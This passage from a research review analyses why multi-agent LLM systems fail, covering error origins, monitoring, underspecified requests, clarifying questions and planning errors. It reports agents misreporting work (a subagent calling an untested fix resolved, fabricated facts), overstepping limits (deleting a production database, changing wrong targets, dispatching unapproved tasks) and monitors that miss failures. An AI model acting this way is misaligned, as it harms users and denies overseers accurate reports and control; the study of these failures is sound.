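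Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan, in 34. None of these responses fully removed the false belief or damaged state, and only four removed part of it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator uses a progress record to detect loops. When it detected one, it would change the next action but keep the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

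These numbers make agents look worse than they are, because the sample contains only failures. A run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected its belief would probably have succeeded, so Wang and colleagues' sample would exclude it. Zhao and colleagues included successes, and 71% of their 610 successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Signs of error appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents reacted to at least one sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Task difficulty may explain part of that gap, since harder tasks could make signs harder to interpret and success less likely.

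An outside observer recognises more failing runs when it knows the goal. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. It recognised 18.2% of such cases when given only the name of the task and 28.8% when given the task's core requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. Even with the requirements, the monitor still missed most cases.

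### Which checks would have reached the faults?

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which kinds of check would have detected the fault and could have acted on the affected part of the system.

| Check | Runs it would reach | Runs where it is the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 70 | 11 |
| A task contract and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
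| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| A rule that stops or escalates a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

The task contract records the outcome wanted, what is out of scope, the evidence required, and the agent's limits and authority. It stays fixed while the plan changes, so somebody can compare a later plan with the written G. Building a check of the whole result is a separate problem. A recorded source is most often the most direct remedy because it would have blocked many of the fabrications.

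These are judgements about what would have helped. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the checks in place, and a judge with access to the evidence might have ignored it, as the agents did.

Returning to an earlier state is a common way to recover from an error, and many agent systems can save checkpoints for this. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the bad information had already spread to state that other agents shared.

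In the database migration, for example, the plan had no subtask for address changes made during the migration, and restoring Thursday's checkpoint would restore that gap too. Returning to a point before the agent wrote the plan would leave it with the same request and no new reason to think about addresses. It might write a better plan the second time, because language models vary from run to run, but restoring the checkpoint doesn't make that likely. Checkpoints are more useful for slips, such as misreading a page. Restoring one also doesn't undo what the agent has changed elsewhere, so the account named "Alex Turner" would have kept its name.

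### What a symptom label leaves out

The best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems records symptoms. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 failure modes in three categories, after six experts closely read 150 traces. They then used OpenAI's o1 model to apply it to 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

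Agreement was high as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three human annotators reached 0.88, though on only 15 traces, and the o1 annotator reached 0.77 against human labels.

The category "system design issues" contains five modes:

- repeating steps (15.7%)
- not recognising when to stop (12.4%)
- disobeying the task specification (11.8%)
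- losing the conversation history (2.8%)
- disobeying the role specification (1.5%)

Together they make up about 44% of the failures recorded. This is a share of all failure labels, not of runs, because one run can have several labels. It is also not the share of specification errors, because an agent can repeat a step even with a good brief, and an agent that disobeys a specification was given one.

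Cemri and colleagues recognize this ambiguity, attributing disobedience variously to the system's design, vague user prompts and the model's limits. In one of their examples, ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, received a request for a word game with a new five-letter word each day. It wrote a program that used a fixed list of words, and did so again when the prompt explicitly ruled out a fixed list. The symptom is the same in both programs, but the first may reflect an unclear request, while the second is plainly a failure to follow a clear one.

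Wang and colleagues tested this more broadly by also giving their 95 runs MAST labels. "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, which had five kinds of origin: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective briefs. Depending on the run, the verifier needed to ask for the source of a claim, look at the environment, or compare the task it was verifying with the one the user had set, so telling it to be more careful would be poor advice for most of these runs. "Disobey task specification" applied to 49 runs, with origins in 11 combinations of phase and affected state. The same annotator assigned both sets of labels, which makes the exact numbers uncertain but is unlikely to account for the overall pattern.

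In one MAST trace, an error entered when agents combined results. A planner asked another agent to test a repair to some charting software. The test opened an interactive window that the agent could not operate, so the agent described what a user should do, said that the problem was resolved, and ended its report with "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked it for the results and declared the repair tested. The labels on this trace describe the subagents' behaviour (disobeying a role and withholding information), but the agent had included the caveat in its report and the planner dropped it.

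MAST's percentages also describe old models, and a current model would have a very different mix of errors. The traces come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, released between 2023 and early 2025. The 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama produced 200 of the traces, and o1 recorded step repetition 196 times in them.

Cemri and colleagues' interventions are more informative because they changed the instructions but not the model. ChatDev originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer roles, including a rule that only a superior agent could end a discussion, raised this to 11 (34.4%). A new structure, in which work continued until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved every review, raised it to 13 (40.6%). On HumanEval, an easier coding benchmark, the same changes raised the score only from 89.6% to 90.3% and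 91.5%, respectively.

A second system attempted 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but dividing the work among three specialised agents gave no significant gain. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy by more than four points. At least some of the failures therefore came from the agents' instructions. We can't tell from these experiments how many, because the clearer prompts also included more instructions to verify the work, and verification can catch errors from any source.

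Some failures don't begin with an agent. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the program that runs the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs, most often the web surfer. The web surfer may well have made mistakes earlier, but it did not write the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

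### Can people agree on the origin?

Annotators agree only to some extent on where the decisive error enters a run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and used a rule that suits the study of briefs. The rule attributes the decisive error to the instruction if the instruction already contains it and the recipient carries it out without repairing the error. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement, but their annotators started from a draft by Claude, which probably made their labels more alike.

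The studies also differ on timing. Runs in *LongRCA Bench* have a median length of 145 steps, and the median distance from an error's origin to the end of the run is 48 steps, so a typical error starts closer to two-thirds of the way through than to the beginning. More than half of these runs are travel-planning tasks, where an agent can go wrong whenever it records another price. In one run, the agent treated a hotel's nightly price as the total for two nights, and repeated checks did not correct the mistake. Early errors are common in the question-answering and command-line tasks, but this pattern does not hold for agents in general.

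Some failures may have no single origin. Rahman and colleagues found no decisive first mistake in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. Wang and colleagues recorded a main origin for each of 95 runs, but in 34 of them they also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure.

Language models are still poor at this kind of diagnosis. The best method tested on Who&When in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. In 2026, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of Rahman and colleagues' long runs, which is a good reason not to rely on any single origin among Claude's 95. On *LongRCA Bench*, five existing methods found the exact step in at most 13.2% of runs. A new method, which also retrieves the instruction an agent was working from and checks whether it already contained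 the error, found the step in 24.1%.

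## How do agents misread a request before dividing it, and does asking help?

Ordinary requests leave out more than the benchmark questions in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, which gave agents little to misread. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted something that later proved necessary. An agent that treats such an instruction as complete starts from the wrong G.

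### Four gaps in a request

- Missing constraint. A company asks an agent to email a discount to every customer and doesn't mention that some customers have opted out of marketing.
- Ambiguous target. An engineer writes "delete the old test server" when the company has three test servers and two of them are old.
- Unstated purpose. A manager asks for a two-page version of a report without saying who will read it, so the agent can't tell which parts matter.
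- An instruction that doesn't serve its purpose. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that tries the payment again. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost. The module would charge customers twice.

The shop owner has already done part of the decomposition. The goal is for customers to pay for each order exactly once, and the owner chose "try the payment again" as a subgoal. The agent receives this subgoal as its G, but it is the wrong one because of a domain property the owner didn't know about. If the agent asked "Do you want a retry module?", the owner would confidently say yes.

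An ambiguous target is much easier to ask about than a missing constraint, because the agent can list the possible targets but has to suspect that a constraint exists before it can ask about it. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes ambiguity, where a request has several plausible readings, from underspecification, where the request lacks information that the agent needs.

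### Acting on a guess

In 2026, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted PocketOS's production database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the company. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to study what agents do with harmless but unclear requests. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of DevOps tasks, routine jobs in software development and operations such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert.

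Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same. Only the wording of the request changes, along three variables:

- Intent clarity (four levels): how explicitly the request states the action.
- Target certainty (four levels): whether the request names one object uniquely or uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several.
- Blast radius (two levels): whether a mistake would stay contained or would spread through a shared or production system.

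The combinations give 32 wordings per family, or 2,208 prompts in total. The agents could run commands without confirmation. After each run, a script checked the state of the environment against the changes the agent should have made. A run counted as acting on the wrong target if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and as going beyond scope if the agent did more than the task needed, for example by using too broad a command.

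| Agent program and model | Wrong target | Beyond scope | Either or both | Asked a question instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

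These are shares of all runs. The paper's headline figure, that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

Target certainty made the most difference. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of runs in which agents acted were entirely safe. When the target was vaguest, 8.6% were, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1%. Unclear intent had a milder effect, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%. Blast radius had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread.

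Agents asked more often as the target became less certain. How often they asked also depended on the program around the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an explicit option.

Some of the overreach has causes other than misreading. Even when there was only one possible target, agents went beyond scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, and some of those cases are probably execution errors, such as a careless command. Two of the three models tested are small, and newer models may guess less. Because a run ends when the agent asks a question, the benchmark measures how often agents ask but not how much an answer would have helped.

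### The outcome wanted and the instruction given

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, for cases like the shop owner's, in which the user doesn't know what is missing. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements that the agent can discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks and never more than two. A simulated user has the same partial understanding of the requirements. When a submission fails, the user learns of one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction. The agent can submit up to four times.

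Each model also attempted the tasks with all five requirements written out. The difference between the two results measures what Liu and colleagues call outcome alignment, the ability to deliver what a task requires when the instruction states only part of it.

With full instructions, the eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks. With partial instructions, they did so on the first submission in only 3% to 28%. Each model's rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, with GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, dropping from 64.1% to 10.9%. This measure is strict because one missed requirement fails the task. The average share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points.

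The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first submission when told that the instruction was evidence about what the user needed than when told to carry it out literally. Adding a separate planning phase did not increase the share of tasks completed by any of the three models tested with it, and Kimi-K3's share fell from 21.9% to 17.2%. The planning agents often stopped exploring early and wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and the next phase then carried out that plan. An early plan can therefore preserve a misreading that further investigation would have corrected.

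Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs, and in 72 of them the agent mishandled evidence about the true requirements. In 21, the agent ran a test whose output showed the violation but changed nothing in response through all four submissions.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the size of the problem, because its designers removed at least three of every five requirements on purpose. The problem looks more moderate in the real conversations, where an agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. It would have had to ask about the other 48%, or guess and wait for a correction.

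### When is a question worth its cost?

Decision theory has a standard answer, which *Value of Information* (2026) applies to conversations between agents and users. The value of a question is the outcome the agent can expect if it acts after hearing the answer, minus the outcome it can expect if it acts now. The agent should ask only if this value exceeds the cost of asking. For a question that would settle the matter completely, the rule becomes simple:

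Ask if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if that guess is wrong, and c is the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose the migration agent isn't sure whether "all customer records" includes closed accounts. It estimates a 20% chance that they're included, so its best guess is to leave them out. Asking would take up 10 minutes of the manager's time, most of it spent regaining concentration.

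- If the company will keep the old database for another month, a wrong guess costs 30 minutes for a second export. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes, less than the 10 minutes for the question, so the agent should go ahead.
- If the company will wipe the old database tonight, a wrong guess costs 50 hours (3,000 minutes) of reconstructing records. The expected loss is 0.2 × 3,000 = 600 minutes, and the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance of being wrong were only 1%, since the expected loss would still be 30 minutes.

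If there is a 50% chance that the manager doesn't know either, the question in the second case saves 300 minutes on average instead of 600, which is still far more than the time it takes to ask. But a question is useless if no answer would change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking for the latest acceptable arrival time could.

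By this rule, the agents in UnderspecBench should have acted less and asked more when a mistake would spread, because L was larger, but their behavior hardly changed.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned the rule into a working method. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how well it could act on each answer, and asks only if that is better than acting now. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even always asking did about 6 points worse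 than the method.

In a separate test on ambiguous questions, users could correct the answer afterwards. The method asked fewer questions there, since L is small when mistakes are easy to correct. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason was less useful, because the model asked fewer questions and its answers became only slightly more correct.

The calculation is only as good as the agent's estimates. An agent that never thinks of closed accounts in effect sets p to zero, so it won't ask, however large the loss.

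### Training agents to ask

According to *HiL Bench*, a benchmark of when agents seek help, Claude Code has a tool for asking questions and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but agents rarely use them at the right time. Better timing seems achievable. *Ask or Assume* (2026) describes a multi-agent coding system that performed as well as agents given complete instructions, and that asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

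Huang and colleagues trained an agent by measuring the value of questions directly. They ran the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs it first asked a particular question, and in others it proceeded as usual. The difference between the average results is the value of that question to that agent, so the value is zero if the agent would ignore the answer. A small additional model learned to predict these values, while the agent learned from the same runs. After training, the system asks whenever the predicted value is positive.

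With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this method had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. In 84.0% of cases, against 77.5%, it also judged correctly whether an instruction was underspecified. Other gains were too small to mean much. In telecom customer service, for example, it scored 24.9% against 24.2%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

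Huang and colleagues also tried guiding the training by how much an answer would reveal about the user. In airline and telecom service, this gave worse results than no guidance. Informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the work.

Even the trained agent resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks where the request lacked information. When the request contained false premises, which is closer to the shop owner's case, it corrected all of them in 51.5% of tasks.

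All these users were simulated, and simulated users tend to be helpful. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for user behaviour that makes agents fail while leaving the task solvable. GPT-5.4's scores fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. The difficult users often gave few details or made their requests bit by bit, and the agents tended to commit too early or lose track of what the user had already said. Because the search targeted difficult users, it doesn't show how an average user behaves. But results from a simulator that answers every question promptly and fully are probably too optimistic.

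### How late can an answer come?

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60% of them do, the answer can have at most 40% of its original value.

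To measure the effect, they removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it automatically at a point set relative to the usual length of a run with full instructions. "Goal" here means what the agent should deliver, and "input" means which data it should use. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information and benchmark | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full request |
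|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early restored nearly all of the lost performance, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. The paper's abstract states that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro even an answer at 90% was better than none. MCP-Atlas's tool-use tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and usually have one correct approach, whereas an agent can often revise code it has already written. The steep drop on MCP-Atlas was also measured on only 18 combinations of task and model. On a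 third benchmark, a simulated office, agents succeeded too rarely for timing to make a visible difference.

When agents decided for themselves when to ask questions, they asked late, if at all. In 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions (3% versus 11%), though the models also differ in other ways.

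A late answer may be especially disruptive for a team of agents. By the halfway point, the orchestrator has usually written several briefs based on its reading of the request, and a correction has to reach every subagent working from them. It is therefore sensible to confirm the goal before dividing it.

### Agreeing on a specification first

Some developers go further and have the agent write a full specification, which the user approves before any work begins. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) examines the records of one such process for Claude Code. The user approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list in turn. A reviewer subagent checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and each executor subagent receives one task and a list of the files it may change. The study covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, including software, books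 and the paper itself.

Even with the request written down, the reviewer's first review of each document reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 cases, including all four specifications. Common defects were technical claims without proof and acceptance criteria that depended on someone's taste. But nobody checked whether the findings were correct, and the reviewer may have been too eager to report defects. Its instructions were to expect none most of the time, yet only 5 of its 111 reports listed none.

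Asking did not prevent every misreading. In one project, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. Abdo and Brom replied vaguely about redoing certain changes, and the orchestrator took this as permission to replace the figures. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes, and Abdo and Brom later had the replacement reversed.

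The executors mostly kept to their files, leaving only one undeclared change in the folder of finished work. But nobody ran the same tasks without the approvals and file lists, so the executors might have behaved just as well without them. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the approvals prevented misread requests or were worth the time they took. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself.

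A paired experiment by Qu and colleagues, described by Abdo and Brom, gives better evidence for one part of the idea. In 76 scenarios, an agent never acted outside the request when the prompt ended by stating what was in and out of scope. When the researchers removed only that statement, the agent acted outside the request in 17.1% of runs. Stating the scope can clearly help, at least when the user knows what it is.

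### What users can't say in advance

Users often can't state every requirement at the start, and they change their criteria when they see results. Abdo and Brom had every reason to follow their own process, but they edited chapters while the agents were working, even though one of their specifications allowed changes to the book only through approved tasks. In other projects they asked for changes partway through a round. The workflow had no rule for such requests, so some orchestrators invented numbered amendments to the task list, which Abdo and Brom then approved.

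Showing users a result can reveal problems that questions would not have. In TiGanEval, MiMo-v2.6-Pro completed 28.1% of tasks on its first submission and 62.5% by its fourth, after the user had seen what went wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol rose only from 10.9% to 29.7%, and none of the eight strongest models matched the result it achieved with full instructions. The most common failure was fixing the problem the user reported without meeting the underlying rule, much as an agent might correct one double charge without preventing the next.

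This objection is strong against a specification that nobody may change, but weaker against one that users can amend. It also suggests which questions to ask first. In the migration, the agent should settle the question of closed accounts before anyone wipes the old database. It can choose a format for customers' addresses itself, list that choice among its assumptions, and show the manager a sample of converted records before importing the rest.

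## How does an agent choose the wrong subtasks?

An agent can understand a request correctly and still divide it badly. Even if the migration agent and the manager agree on which customer records to move, the plan can go wrong in six ways.

| Error | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subgoal | Completeness | Login details sit in a separate system, and no subtask moves them. |
| False domain property | Completeness, which now holds only on paper | The plan matches records by email address, but some couples share one. |
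| Conflicting subgoals | Consistency, at least in some circumstances | One subtask locks the old database while another keeps accounts editable. |
| Subgoal its assignee can't achieve | The rule that one agent can take responsibility for each lowest subgoal | A subagent must prevent interruptions to a website it can't see. |
| Measurable stand-in | Completeness | "Every record has arrived" becomes "both databases have the same number of rows". |
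| Unrequested work | Minimality | The agent also merges accounts that look like duplicates. |

Missing subgoals include prohibitions, which are easy to leave off a list of things to do. In Letier and van Lamsweerde's mine pump example, switching the pump on when the high-water flag is up doesn't achieve the goal by itself, because something else might switch the pump off again. The specification also needs a rule against switching it off while the flag is up. The migration needs a similar rule against deleting the old database before someone has checked the import.

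Conflicts are easier to see once someone writes the subgoals as rules for actions. Letier and van Lamsweerde distinguish a trigger, which obliges an agent to act, from a precondition, which permits it to act. If an action's trigger holds while its precondition fails, the agent is required to do something it isn't permitted to do, and the contradiction comes from two conflicting goals. In the migration, the old database must save a new address as soon as a customer enters it, to keep accounts usable. But it may save only when no export is running, to keep the export consistent. Each rule looks sensible, but the database can't follow both when a customer enters an address during an export.

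Unrequested work can undo a subgoal that was already in the plan, even though a complete set of subgoals formally stays complete when an agent adds another. For example, if an agent moving records to a new database also merges accounts, it can no longer move every record, so its plan is inconsistent as well as wasteful.

### Subgoals that an agent can't achieve

Letier and van Lamsweerde give five reasons why an agent can't realise a goal, such as being unable to observe or control something the goal mentions. Under their strict definition, an agent can realise a goal only if it can behave in a way that allows exactly the courses of events the goal allows. A pump controller that can't sense the water level could ensure that the pump is on at high water by never switching it off, but this doesn't count because it is more restrictive than the goal requires.

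A subagent can do the same. Suppose its brief is to leave confidential notes out of the export, but it can't tell which notes are confidential. It can meet the subgoal by leaving out every note, but the company then loses its notes.

Letier and van Lamsweerde's main example is the London Ambulance Service. For every urgent call, an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11 minutes should set off within 3 minutes. The dispatch software can't achieve this goal for three reasons, and each has its own repair:

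- The software can't observe where the incident is. A control assistant therefore records the location on a form, and the software uses the form. This adds a subgoal that the form is accurate. The software needs similar records of where the ambulances are.
- It can't make an ambulance move. It therefore issues an order, and the crew has a separate subgoal of acting on it.
- Sometimes no ambulance is near enough. A new subgoal therefore keeps one within 11 minutes of every location. Where people can tolerate an occasional failure, they can weaken the original goal instead.

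A planner who wrote only "send the nearest ambulance" would have missed most of this.

The form also shows when a stand-in is legitimate. The software can act on the recorded location instead of the real one as long as someone is responsible for keeping the two equal. Letier and van Lamsweerde call keeping them equal an accuracy goal, and blame neglected accuracy goals for many serious accidents. An agent that checks an import by comparing row counts has a stand-in but no accuracy goal. If the import drops 200 records and duplicates 200 others, the counts still agree.

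An orchestrator can sometimes repair an unachievable subgoal by giving the subagent another tool or more information, but some divisions are bad from the start. *AgentWeave* (2026), which describes a system for running agents efficiently, gives the example of a question about the film *We're No Angels*. The question mentions three escaped convicts, names the actors who played two of them, and asks who played the third. Splitting it after the first sentence leaves one agent with nothing to answer and the other with a question that no longer names the film. AgentWeave leaves a question whole when it can't establish that a split is safe.

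### What do agents' plans get wrong?

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated planning from execution in 104 tasks on live websites. They turned experts' notes on the essential steps of each task into a reference plan, then used a language model to compare the agents' plans with it. They tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small models from 2025.

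The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano, which completed the most tasks. It wrote plans in ordinary English and in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each step has preconditions and effects.

| | English plans | PDDL plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reference steps matched in full | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Reference steps matched in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Reference steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 22.7% |
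| Reference steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent's steps that match no reference step | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of subgoals (reference plans: 3.0) | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The agents often added extra steps but rarely omitted any, the opposite of what the spacecraft records would suggest. But the instructions were explicit and the reference plans averaged only three steps, so the agents had little to omit. Comparing two plans also can't reveal a step missing from both. The result counts against the prediction that omissions dominate, but only for short tasks whose requirements are already in the request.

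Some of the surplus steps were sensible precautions. In a plan for finding a video game guide, the agent added a second search in case the first found nothing. The partial matches look more worrying. One reference plan was to find Audis made between 1992 and 2015, but the agent's plan filtered for cars made before 2015, which removed the lower limit and excluded 2015 itself.

Even with the human reference plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. Execution was the larger problem for these models. Stronger models probably execute better, in which case bad plans would account for a larger share of their failures.

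If a subgoal failed, the agents could also revise the plan once. The revised plans succeeded more often but were less like the reference plans. Full matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in English and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL. By then the agent had seen the website and knew more about the domain, so resemblance to a human plan is an imperfect measure of whether a plan is right.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

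Most coding agents carry out their own plans instead of delegating to subagents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions with at least one tool call, and only 7.8% started a subagent. Whether a planned subtask is right or wrong matters less if the agent ignores the plan.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then work in an ordinary loop with the plan in view. The researchers counted an agent as following its plan if it carried out all the steps that a program could check, in order, even if it took other actions in between.

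| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Agents kept short plans more often than long ones. On ALFWorld, Gemma kept 49.6% of plans with four or five steps and 4.8% of those with six or seven.

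Judging whether an agent kept to its plan is partly subjective. On 100 ALFWorld runs, two human annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35), and the program agreed with each of them about as well. Leaving a plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent that discovers a false assumption should change its plan.

Agents succeeded more often when a program forced them to follow the plan's structure. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 48.0% in the ordinary loop to 84.0% when an orchestrator divided the task into subgoals and passed them to workers. On code repair, it rose from 36.0% to 44.2%. These programs also changed how the agents planned and divided the work, so following the plan may explain only part of the gain.

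The same experiment suggests that many planned steps were unnecessary. DeepSeek's orchestrator finished its whole plan in only 37.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, so in at least 47% of tasks it succeeded with steps left over. Some of the leftover steps were probably searches for an object the agent had already found.

A language model also rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings barely predicted success (no correlation exceeded 0.181). Most average ratings lay between 2.4 and 2.9, which left little variation to correlate with success. A judge that reads only the plan also can't check whether the mug is in the cupboard, so it can give a high rating to a plan that depends on a false domain property.

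### How accurately do language models build goal models?

A goal model is a diagram or list that shows which subgoals refine which goals. *Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) used GPT-4o to build such models from 34 interviews in which students asked other students about the apps they used.

The first task was to find the goals. Sharfuddin and Breaux report that GPT-4o matched 62.0% of the goals that the interviewers had listed, but by their counts it matched 173 of 249, or 69%. The 62.0% figure includes in the total another 30 goals that only GPT-4o found.

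The second task was to link the goals. The reported accuracy of 72.2% combines two kinds of judgement:

- GPT-4o had linked 300 of the sampled pairs, and 227 of these links (76%) were right.
- It had left 250 sampled pairs unlinked, and 80 of these (32%) should have had a link.

The standard for a correct link was fairly loose. One goal counted as refining another if, for example, it described the same activity more specifically or was a step in it. Even so, the two annotators agreed poorly at first (a kappa of 0.288) and reached 0.711 only after writing four rules. One of them then labelled the remaining pairs alone.

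A later study from the same university, *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026), used the method with GPT-5.4 mini. One of the three researchers checked 15 generated models and found 82% of the refinements accurate. This is higher than the earlier 72.2%, but the two figures may not be comparable. If the check covered only the links that the model had drawn, 82% should be compared with the earlier figure of 76%. Models in the study averaged between 51 and 69 links, so at 82% accuracy an average model would contain about 9 to 12 wrong ones.

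Neither check tested completeness, because both looked at individual links and not at whether a goal's subgoals are enough to achieve it. In one goal model, GPT-4o placed "understand key points and summarize received emails" under "organize and classify incoming emails". Someone might accept that link, but an assistant could summarise every email and leave the inbox unsorted. The parent goal needs other subgoals, and judging one pair at a time won't show whether the goal model includes them.

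### Does finer division make work more reliable?

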